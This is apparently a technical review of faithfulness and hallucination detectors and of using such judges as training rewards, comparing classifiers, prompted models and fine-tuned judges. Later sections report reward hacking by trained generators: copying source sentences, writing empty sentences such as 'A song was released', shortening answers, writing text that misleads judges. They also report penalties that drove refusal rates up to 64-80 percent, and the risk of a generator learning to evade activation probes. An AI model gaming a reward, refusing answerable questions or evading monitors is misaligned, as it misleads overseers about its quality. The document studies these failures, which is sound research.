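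SHAM-Bench tests detectors on RAGTruth and six other test sets. The fine-tuned Llama-2-13B has the highest average span-F1 over its six tasks (0.518), followed by GPT-5-mini prompted to reason (0.498) and LettuceDetect (0.482). Two other fine-tuned detectors, FAVA and PsiloQA, score 0.381 and 0.239.

RAGTruth supplies two of the six tasks and part of a third, which favours detectors trained on it. The next table separates its three test sets from the other six. Each figure is a plain average of Huang and Lane's scores, multiplied by 100.

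| Detector | RAGTruth | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 78 | 37 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 71 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 56 | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini, no reasoning | 46 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 63 | 37 |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 20 | 35 |

Outside RAGTruth, the fine-tuned detectors lose their lead. They do no better than a prompted Qwen3-4B, and GPT-5-mini scores about ten points higher than they do. GPT-5-mini's scores also vary the least across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.21 for LettuceDetect and 0.19 for the Llama model.

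SHAM-Bench gives full marks for an empty list when an output has no unfaithful spans, so a detector that never flagged anything would average 65 on the RAGTruth sets. FAVA, which was trained on invented errors, scores 76 on RAGTruth's summaries, slightly below the 77 it would get for marking nothing. That score doesn't support Huang and Lane's suggestion that FAVA does well on the summaries because they resemble its training format.

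The same rule exaggerates the value of reasoning. Huang and Lane call reasoning the most important factor for prompted models and write that it helps every model on every task. Qwen3-4B improved greatly on RAGTruth, largely because it stopped marking faithful text as unfaithful. On the other test sets it gained only two points on average, and its score on biographies fell from 0.362 to 0.328. GPT-5-mini gained four points on those sets, so reasoning seems to help it more generally.

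At the sentence level, GPT-5-mini has the highest F1, at 0.691. LettuceDetect and the Llama model both score 0.638, MiniCheck 0.632 and AlignScore 0.595. MiniCheck scores highest on summaries, at 0.737, without any training on RAGTruth. AlignScore scores only 0.290 on data-to-text, probably because it wasn't trained on structured records and so flags supported sentences.

Some of these drops could come from the cut-off, because one that suits RAGTruth may be too high or too low for other datasets. Ridder and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring AUROC, which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 50 percent. LettuceDetect's AUROC is 91.9 percent on RAGTruth's answers but 77.0, 65.8 and 60.9 percent on three other question-answering datasets. Changing the cut-off can't fix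 this, because the scores don't separate the two kinds of response well on those datasets.

The drop isn't universal. On short factual questions paired with a passage that either agreed or conflicted with what the model already knew, LettuceDetect's AUROC was between 93 and 97. MiniCheck, which wasn't trained on any of these datasets, scored between 95 and 98 on the same questions but only 63.1 on RAGTruth's answers.

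### Code and tool output

Language models increasingly write from sources that aren't prose, such as program files and the output of software tools. Kovács and colleagues built a benchmark for these cases. For code, they took real bug fixes from public software projects and had a language model insert small errors, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. The detector reads the request, the relevant files and the proposed fix, and marks the errors.

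The 2B generative model and a 307-million-parameter token classifier were fine-tuned on the same examples, which included the new material as well as RAGTruth and PsiloQA. The table gives results on the 2,015 code examples.

| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span-F1 | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B generative model, fine-tuned | 59.6 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 83.5 |
| Token classifier, fine-tuned | 61.9 | 43.0 | 50.8 | 77.0 |
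| LettuceDetect-Large | 11.2 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 68.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550B), prompted | 13.2 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 70.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 13.5 | 50.1 | 21.2 | 69.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | – | – | – | 67 |

About half of these fixes contain an error, so flagging every one would give a verdict F1 of 67. MiniCheck gets exactly this score, with 100 percent recall. LettuceDetect and the two very large prompted models score only slightly higher.

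The prompted models fail partly because they often mark correct new lines as fabricated when the source doesn't contain them. A bug fix has to contain new code, so a judge should check whether that code follows from the request and fits the existing files. A prompt that explained the task raised Nemotron's precision only from 10.8 to 13.2 percent. On material closer to ordinary documents (research papers, software manuals and Wikipedia pages), gpt-oss-120b did far better, with a span-F1 of 60 to 67, while the 2B model scored between 75 and 87.

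The 2B model beats the token classifier on every source, by 4.7 points overall and 9.4 on code. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning, and the 2B model writes at most a short explanation for each span, so long reasoning can't explain the gap. The 2B model is also more than six times larger and has a context window four times as long, which matters for long program files. A third model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, also generates its spans but scored 50.7 on code, no better than the token classifier.

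*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tests the answers that a model gives after using a tool. In one example, a tool converts a printing colour to screen values and returns a red value of 95, but the answer gives 184. Other answers add unsupported facts or offer to do something that no available tool can do, such as booking a table.

| Detector | Training data | Span-F1 | Response-level F1 |
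|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | none | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| ModernBERT-large | RAGTruth | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |

ModernBERT-large is a token classifier, while Qwen3.5-2B is a generative model that writes out the error type and the spans. When trained on RAGTruth, both transfer about equally badly at locating errors. When trained on ToolHACE, both score above 93 on whole responses, but the generative model scores 14 points higher on spans.

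The span scores favour prompted models, because Ivanov and colleagues count only unfaithful responses whose error type the detector identified correctly. False alarms on faithful answers therefore do not lower a detector's score, and each detector is scored on a different set of responses. In their table, adding worked examples to the prompt changes span-F1 by two points or less, although they describe the effect as a sharp reduction.

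### Invented errors and real ones

Both benchmarks rely heavily on invented errors, which gives fine-tuned detectors an advantage because a detector trained and tested on errors from the same process can learn the patterns that process produces. In the first version of ToolHACE, 99 percent of the answers that offered an impossible action ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have spotted them without reading the tool's output. Ivanov and colleagues found this pattern and removed it, but subtler ones could remain.

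Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *HalluPeer*, using detectors that look for false statements about a scientific paper in its peer reviews. When classifying whole reviews, four existing fact-checking systems were close to chance, although they saw only retrieved excerpts of each paper. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.68, and a fine-tuned generative model with three billion parameters had 0.84. Using different language models to insert the errors in the test set changed detection F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the fine-tuned detectors had learned more than one model's style of error.

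The researchers also tested their largest detector, with 32 billion parameters, on 1,161 real reviews in which they had found 20 errors. It caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1 percent of the reviews without errors. If each error was in a different review, that is about 252 false alarms, and only 7 percent of the flagged reviews contained an error. In the benchmark, where errors are common, the same kind of detector had a precision of 96 percent.

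### The cost of a judgement

None of these papers compares the running times of a classifier and a trained judge on the same hardware, but we can estimate the computation each needs. Dong and colleagues use a standard approximation that running a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 2 × N × D operations. Suppose the source has 850 tokens and the response has ten sentences of 15 tokens each.

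| Detector | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Large (0.4B) | 1,000 | 0.8 trillion |
| Qwen3-4B with a scoring network | 1,000 | 8 trillion |
| SOPO judge (4B) | 1,000 read, 751 written | 14 trillion |
| GRPO judge (4B) | 1,000 read, 1,250 written | 18 trillion |
| MiniCheck-7B, one sentence at a time | 8,650 | 121 trillion |

The SOPO judge needs about 17 times as much computation as LettuceDetect. The difference in waiting time may be greater, because the judge generates its 751 tokens one after another while the classifier labels all its tokens at once.

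A classifier doesn't always use less compute than a generative judge, though. MiniCheck-7B uses the most of any detector here because it has to process the source again for every sentence. If the software stores its work on the source and reuses it, the total falls to about 14 trillion operations, the same as for the SOPO judge.

Large prompted models cost far more. In the FaithLens tests, a judgement by GPT-5.2 cost about 150 times as much as one by FaithLens. Training also takes GPU time, but only once. Dong and colleagues used 286 hours for GRPO and 316 for SOPO, not counting what it took to produce the reasoning examples and marked spans.

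### Choosing how much to flag

A developer can adjust a classifier after training by moving its cut-off. Suppose a missed error costs M and a false alarm costs A. If the response is unfaithful with probability p, leaving it unflagged costs p × M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × A. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

The best cut-off is 0.1 if a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if the reverse is true. These values are right only if a score of 0.1 means a 10 percent chance of an error, which may not hold on new kinds of text.

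One cut-off may not suit every task either. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* scores each word of a response by how well it can predict that word from the source, and flags words that score below 0.68. The researchers chose this cut-off on 1,000 held-out examples. The detector then found 82.7 percent of the unfaithful text in answers but only 38.0 percent in summaries, at about the same precision.

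Unlike a classifier, a generative judge has no cut-off to adjust, because its training fixes how readily it flags responses. The GRPO and CAPO versions of the 4B judge have almost the same verdict F1, but the CAPO version finds about 41 more unfaithful responses and raises about 60 more false alarms. A developer could make a similar trade with a classifier by changing the cut-off, but with the judge it took a second training run.

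A developer can get a score from a judge without retraining it, for example by sampling ten judgements and counting how many flag the response. This takes ten times as much compute as a single judgement. The developer can also read the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict, but this reflects only the one line of reasoning it has just written.

### When to use which

A token classifier is among the best options for large volumes of familiar text when labeled examples are available. It takes little compute, gives the exact positions of errors, and has a threshold that can be adjusted as the consequences of mistakes change. LettuceDetect is a strong choice for question answering in particular, where it locates errors slightly better than SOPO.

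A fine-tuned generative model is worth the extra cost when exact spans matter and the errors are harder to find, as in code and tool output. The developer can start with supervised fine-tuning without reasoning, which was enough for the 2B models. Reinforcement learning makes sense later if the spans are still not good enough. For verdicts alone, the RAGTruth results give little reason to use it, unless the judge will be used on kinds of text missing from its training data.

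When no marked examples are available, the choice of method depends on whether the source is prose or code. For ordinary prose, MiniCheck can check sentences, and a large prompted model can also mark spans and explain them. The prompted model is safer when the kinds of text vary, provided someone can review its many false alarms. For code, neither was much better than flagging everything, so a few thousand task-specific examples are likely to help more than a larger model.

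A developer could also use a classifier with a low cut-off to screen every response and send only the flagged ones to a judge. If the classifier flags 40 percent of responses, the judge has 60 percent fewer to check. But unfaithful responses that the classifier misses never reach the judge. If the classifier catches 95 percent of unfaithful responses and the judge confirms 85 percent of those, together they find about 81 percent of all unfaithful responses.

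## Using the judge to train a text generator

A judge that finds unfaithful text can also supply the reward for training a generator to write less of it. In HARPO, Yu and colleagues use HA-GRM to reward a generator for both faithfulness and good writing, because a generator rewarded for only one tends to get worse at the other.

### From flagged spans to a reward

The faithfulness reward depends on HA-GRM's list of unfaithful spans:

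reward = 1 if the list is empty

reward = −(length of the flagged text / length of the response) otherwise

HA-GRM also compares the response with a reference answer to produce a writing reward. The generator receives this reward only if HA-GRM flagged nothing.

Suppose the generator writes four summaries of a news story, each 500 characters long, and the writing reward ranges from 0 to 1.

| Summary | Writing reward | Flagged text | Total reward | Advantage |
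|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written, nothing flagged | 0.8 | 0 | 1.80 | +1.28 |
| Dull, nothing flagged | 0.2 | 0 | 1.20 | +0.63 |
| Well written, one wrong date | 0.8 (withheld) | 5 characters | −0.01 | −0.69 |
| Well written, half of it invented | 0.8 (withheld) | 250 characters | −0.50 | −1.22 |

One wrong date lowers the well-written summary's score by 1.81 points, and inventing half of the text lowers it by only another 0.49. The generator therefore gains far more from removing its last error than from reducing a large number of errors. The score also drops by 1.81 points when HA-GRM flags a correct date by mistake.

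The exact share of flagged text matters most when HA-GRM flags every summary in a group. If the shares are 1, 2, 2 and 2 percent, GRPO reinforces only the first summary, even though the difference may just reflect where HA-GRM started and ended its spans. The generator can also lower the share by writing more, because a five-character error is 1 percent of 500 characters but 0.5 percent of 1,000.

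The usual alternative is to average the two rewards, which Yu and colleagues call linear mixture. If w is the writing reward and s the flagged share, the average is (1 + w)/2 for a clean response and (w − s)/2 for a flagged one. GRPO cancels the division by two, so if the writing reward is on the same scale in both methods, the only difference from HARPO is that a flagged response keeps its writing reward. This matters when all the responses contain errors. With averaging, a response with a writing reward of 0.8 and 10 percent of its text flagged ranks above one with a writing reward of 0.5 and 1 percent flagged, while HARPO ranks the second higher.

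### From creative to faithful training data

The generator trains on 3,000 creative-writing prompts, 2,217 RAGTruth summarisation inputs and 1,452 questions from HaluEval. Yu and colleagues change the mixture as training proceeds. At step t of T, the share of creative prompts is

share = 0.9 × cos(πt / 2T) + 0.05

The share of creative writing prompts in the training data starts at 95 percent and ends at 5 percent. It falls slowly at first, and is still 50 percent two thirds of the way through training. Yu and colleagues start with creative writing because the generator can already do it fairly well, which should keep early training stable. The final 5 percent is meant to stop the generator from forgetting how to write creatively.

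### Results on Qwen3-4B

Yu and colleagues tested the generators on 831 documents to summarise and 2,556 questions that require several retrieved passages. They used HA-GRM to label unfaithful responses. The writing scores come from the creative-writing prompts and the other difficult prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0.

| Training | Flagged summaries (%) | Flagged answers (%) | Creative writing | Other difficult prompts |
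|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Linear mixture | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |
| HARPO, fixed data mixture | 4.09 | 1.17 | 23.65 | – |
| HARPO, faithful to creative | 9.64 | 1.72 | 34.30 | – |

HARPO reduced the number of flagged summaries from 61 to 9. Training on faithfulness alone reduced it to 6, but the generator's responses quickly became shorter and its writing scores fell by almost half. Shorter summaries make fewer claims that could be unfaithful, so some of that improvement may come from omitting information. Training on writing alone made the responses steadily longer and more than tripled the number of flagged summaries. With HARPO, the responses got longer until about step 60 and then levelled off.

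Compared with linear mixture, HARPO had 22 fewer flagged summaries and about 3 more flagged answers. It scored slightly lower on creative writing but more than twice as high on the other difficult prompts. Withholding the writing reward may not explain these differences. With a fixed data mixture, HARPO had 34 flagged summaries, slightly more than linear mixture's 31, and a lower creative-writing score. If linear mixture also used a fixed mixture, which Yu and colleagues don't specify, the improvement on summaries comes from the order of the data, not the reward.

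The order of training matters. When Yu and colleagues reversed it, ending with creative writing, the generator wrote more flagged summaries than before any training. They ran each experiment once, so the small differences could be noise. HARPO also improved generators of other sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the 8B model, the share of flagged summaries fell from 4.93 to 1.56 percent, and the creative-writing score rose from 33.76 to 41.43.

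### When the judge is also the examiner

All of these error rates come from HA-GRM, which also supplied the reward. Training makes responses more likely when HA-GRM flags nothing, whether they are faithful or contain errors that it fails to detect. The test then misses the same kinds of errors. On RAGTruth, HA-GRM misses about four in ten unfaithful summaries.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that HA-GRM is as accurate on the untrained generator's summaries as on RAGTruth's, where its precision is 81 percent and its recall is 61 percent. A flagged rate of 7.34 percent would then mean that 9.8 percent of the summaries are unfaithful: 5.9 percent that HA-GRM catches and 3.8 percent that it misses. If training removed only errors of the kind it catches, the true rate would fall by about half, to 4.7 percent, even though the flagged rate fell by 85 percent. The reduction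 would be smaller still if the generator learned to make more of the errors that HA-GRM misses.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to keep the shared evaluator in mind, but they report no check by people or a second detector. Even a small classifier would have helped, such as HHEM-2.1, which *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* used to score reasoning sentence by sentence.

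The writing scores have a related weakness, because HA-GRM learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard-v2.0, which Yu and colleagues then used to test the generator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that generators trained with reasoning judges can learn to score well by writing text that misleads judges. Such text also scored well on Arena-Hard, so a high score there doesn't rule out that the generator learned to mislead judges.

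Some of a judge's errors are more likely to spread than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. When the judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But when a judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model refused 98 percent of new questions of that kind. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the damage. For a faithfulness judge, this suggests that a consistent gap, such as RAGTruth's many unmarked generalisations, is more dangerous than occasional random mistakes.

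Testing a generator with a judge that wasn't used in training can change the measured gain. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a generator trained and tested with the same judge. A different judge gave the trained generator the same average score, 0.795, but scored the untrained one higher than the first judge had, at 0.772, so the gain shrank. The generators also wrote new responses for the second test, which could account for some of the change.

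Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, used two models other than the reward model to test generators trained with a faithfulness reward for each reasoning step. For a 1.7B generator, rewarding only the answer lowered the share of faithful steps from about 68 to 64 percent, while adding the step reward raised it to 74 percent. This is better evidence than a test by the reward model itself, but the two models were not fully independent because one had also helped label the reward model's training data.

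### Copying instead of writing

Even a reward that detects every unfaithful sentence can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied long answers written from retrieved passages. Its basic reward was the share of sentences that a version of MiniCheck judged to be supported. A generator can raise this reward by copying sentences from the passages, since a passage nearly always supports a sentence copied from it.

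RAGTruth's human labels show the same pattern. Annotators had marked errors in 12.2 percent of the sentences that models wrote themselves, but in only 1.9 percent of those they copied. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences is copied, and the checker accepts a share c of copied sentences and a share a of the others, then

reward = a + ρ × (c − a)

For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, copying everything would raise the expected reward from 0.847 (a) to 0.958 (c) without making any of the model's own sentences more reliable.

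Training with GRPO and no penalty for drifting from the original model raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9 percent. The share of copied words rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers contained 27.6 percent of the correct short answers that ASQA looks for, down from 45.5 percent before training. Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut, writing sentences such as "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8 percent, but it gave only 0.5 percent of the correct answers.

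The obvious remedies for copying made the generator refuse more questions. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model held copying at its old level but raised refusals from 6.1 to 14.7 percent. A direct penalty on copying made the generator refuse 64.5 percent of the questions.

A model could exploit HARPO's faithfulness reward with the same shortcut, because a summary made of sentences copied from the story would normally earn the full point. The writing reward may discourage this, but Yu and colleagues report only how long the summaries are, not how much of their text is copied.

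### Credit for the model's own sentences

Pham, Vu and colleagues' solution is Authored-Sentence Credit, or ASC. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying.** Less than half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages.
- **Content.** The checker does not accept the sentence when it sees only the question. This excludes sentences like "A song was released" in answer to a question about a song.
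- **Support.** The checker gives a probability p above 0.5 that the passages support the sentence.

A sentence that passes earns

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1, so the generator gets more credit by writing sentences that the checker is sure about.

ASC also changes GRPO to compare each sentence with every other sentence in the group's answers and give each sentence its own advantage. For example, two three-sentence answers might each contain two supported sentences that the model wrote. The third sentence is copied in one answer and unsupported in the other. This example assumes that the checker is certain and that every sentence has content.

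| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, written and supported | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| First answer, copied | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Second answer, written and supported | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported | −1.00 | −1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones because they share an answer with an error. ASC reinforces all four good sentences. HARPO has the same problem as ordinary GRPO, since it gives a negative advantage to all 500 characters of the summary with one wrong date.

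The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five question sets. Gemma-4-31B judged the unsupported sentences, and a second checker counted the supported ones. Neither was used in training.

| Training | Own sentences unsupported (%) | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.92 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
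| The same with a copying penalty | 0.92 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward without the extra tests | 3.09 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.87 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

The copying penalty gives the lowest error rate, mainly because the generator hardly answers anything. ASC is the only method here that lowers the error rate while producing more supported text. Across four generators and the five question sets, it reduced the error rate by a median of 38 percent and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46 percent.

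Pham and colleagues also had people check sentences by Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions. The annotators found 33.2 percent of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8 percent after ASC. This reduction of a quarter is smaller than the 38 percent measured with Gemma for the same model and questions, but it confirms that the improvement is real. Two language models that compared whole answers rated ASC's about as good as the untrained model's.

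Removing the copying test raised the share of copied words to 33.3 percent, and removing the content test doubled the error rate on one set of expert questions. ASC rewards supported sentences but never a refusal, so the trained model usually answered questions that the passages could not answer and that the untrained model had rightly refused. Gemma generally chose the refusal over the answer in these cases. A close paraphrase also counts as the model's own sentence, although ASC did not produce more of these in most tests.

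Other methods use even smaller units. *BALTO* (2026) gives each unfaithful token an advantage of −1 and divides an equal positive total among the faithful factual tokens. If a response has 5 unfaithful tokens and 50 faithful factual ones, each of the 50 gets +0.1. This balance is meant to keep the generator from writing less to avoid penalties or adding safe facts to collect rewards. Span labels can also be used for training without reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful spans in generated summaries, then fine-tunes a summariser using these marks.

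### One verdict for the whole response

By contrast, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between a response and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. It measures truth about the world rather than faithfulness to a given source, but the question of whether errors should receive graded penalties applies to both.

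Chen and colleagues argue that the binary reward is less noisy than VeriScore, a graded alternative that splits a response into claims, checks each one and calculates the share that the pages support. VeriScore's result can change with the style of the response or a mistake in splitting it up, and a generator can raise it by adding irrelevant facts or sticking to obvious statements. The binary check assesses the whole response at once, gives no partial credit and is two to four times faster.

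The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of responses.

| Training | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The two rewards reduced false claims by similar amounts, but only the binary one preserved the general quality of responses. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). This suggests the generator mostly dropped claims that were wrong. On short questions, it learned to say that it didn't know, which it did for 55 percent of one set.

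An all-or-nothing reward strongly favors short responses. If each claim is independently correct 95 percent of the time, a response with 10 claims passes 60 percent of the time and one with 30 claims only 21 percent. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the generator exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative responses.

The experiments don't show that binary rewards are always better. Training with VeriScore as a binary reward, with a cut-off at 0.5, still lowered response quality, so judging the response as a whole seems to matter too. HARPO's reward is already close to binary because of the large jump when HA-GRM flags anything. When every response contains an error, a binary reward would give the generator no signal. The graded part of HARPO's reward still provides one, but that signal depends on noisy span lengths.

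The binary reward would also need a stricter test for faithfulness. It penalises only contradictions, so a claim that isn't in the sources can still earn the full point. In the restaurant example, nothing in the record contradicts the catering claim, so it might pass.

### Reading doubt from internal activations

The judge doesn't have to generate text. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes, small networks that read another model's activations (the internal values it computes while processing text). Their idea is that a model may represent its uncertainty about a claim internally even if it states the claim confidently. They tested this on Gemma-3-12B-IT with long factual answers, so their work also concerns truth rather than faithfulness to a source.

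One probe marks checkable claims in the text, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. If the estimate is high enough, the generator must maintain, retract or correct the claim in a separate context. Two more probes score its retractions and corrections. The reward combines these scores with checks that the text is readable and relevant. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

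The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the generator becoming more accurate by itself. Another 13 points came from resolving the claims the probes had flagged. The remaining 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which apparently made the rest of the answer more careful. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model writes, whereas HARPO uses its judge only during training. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

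The probes detected 56 percent of the false claims, and 85 percent of the claims they flagged were false. The generator corrected 22 percent of the detected false claims and retracted 36 percent, leaving 42 percent unresolved.

Training against a probe also risks teaching the generator to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects errors. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the generator's text. The generator could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly, but its corrections kept improving according to Gemini's assessment. It also made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't simply writing less.

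Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistake in its fact-checking could affect both. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand, so the results are better supported than HARPO's error rates.
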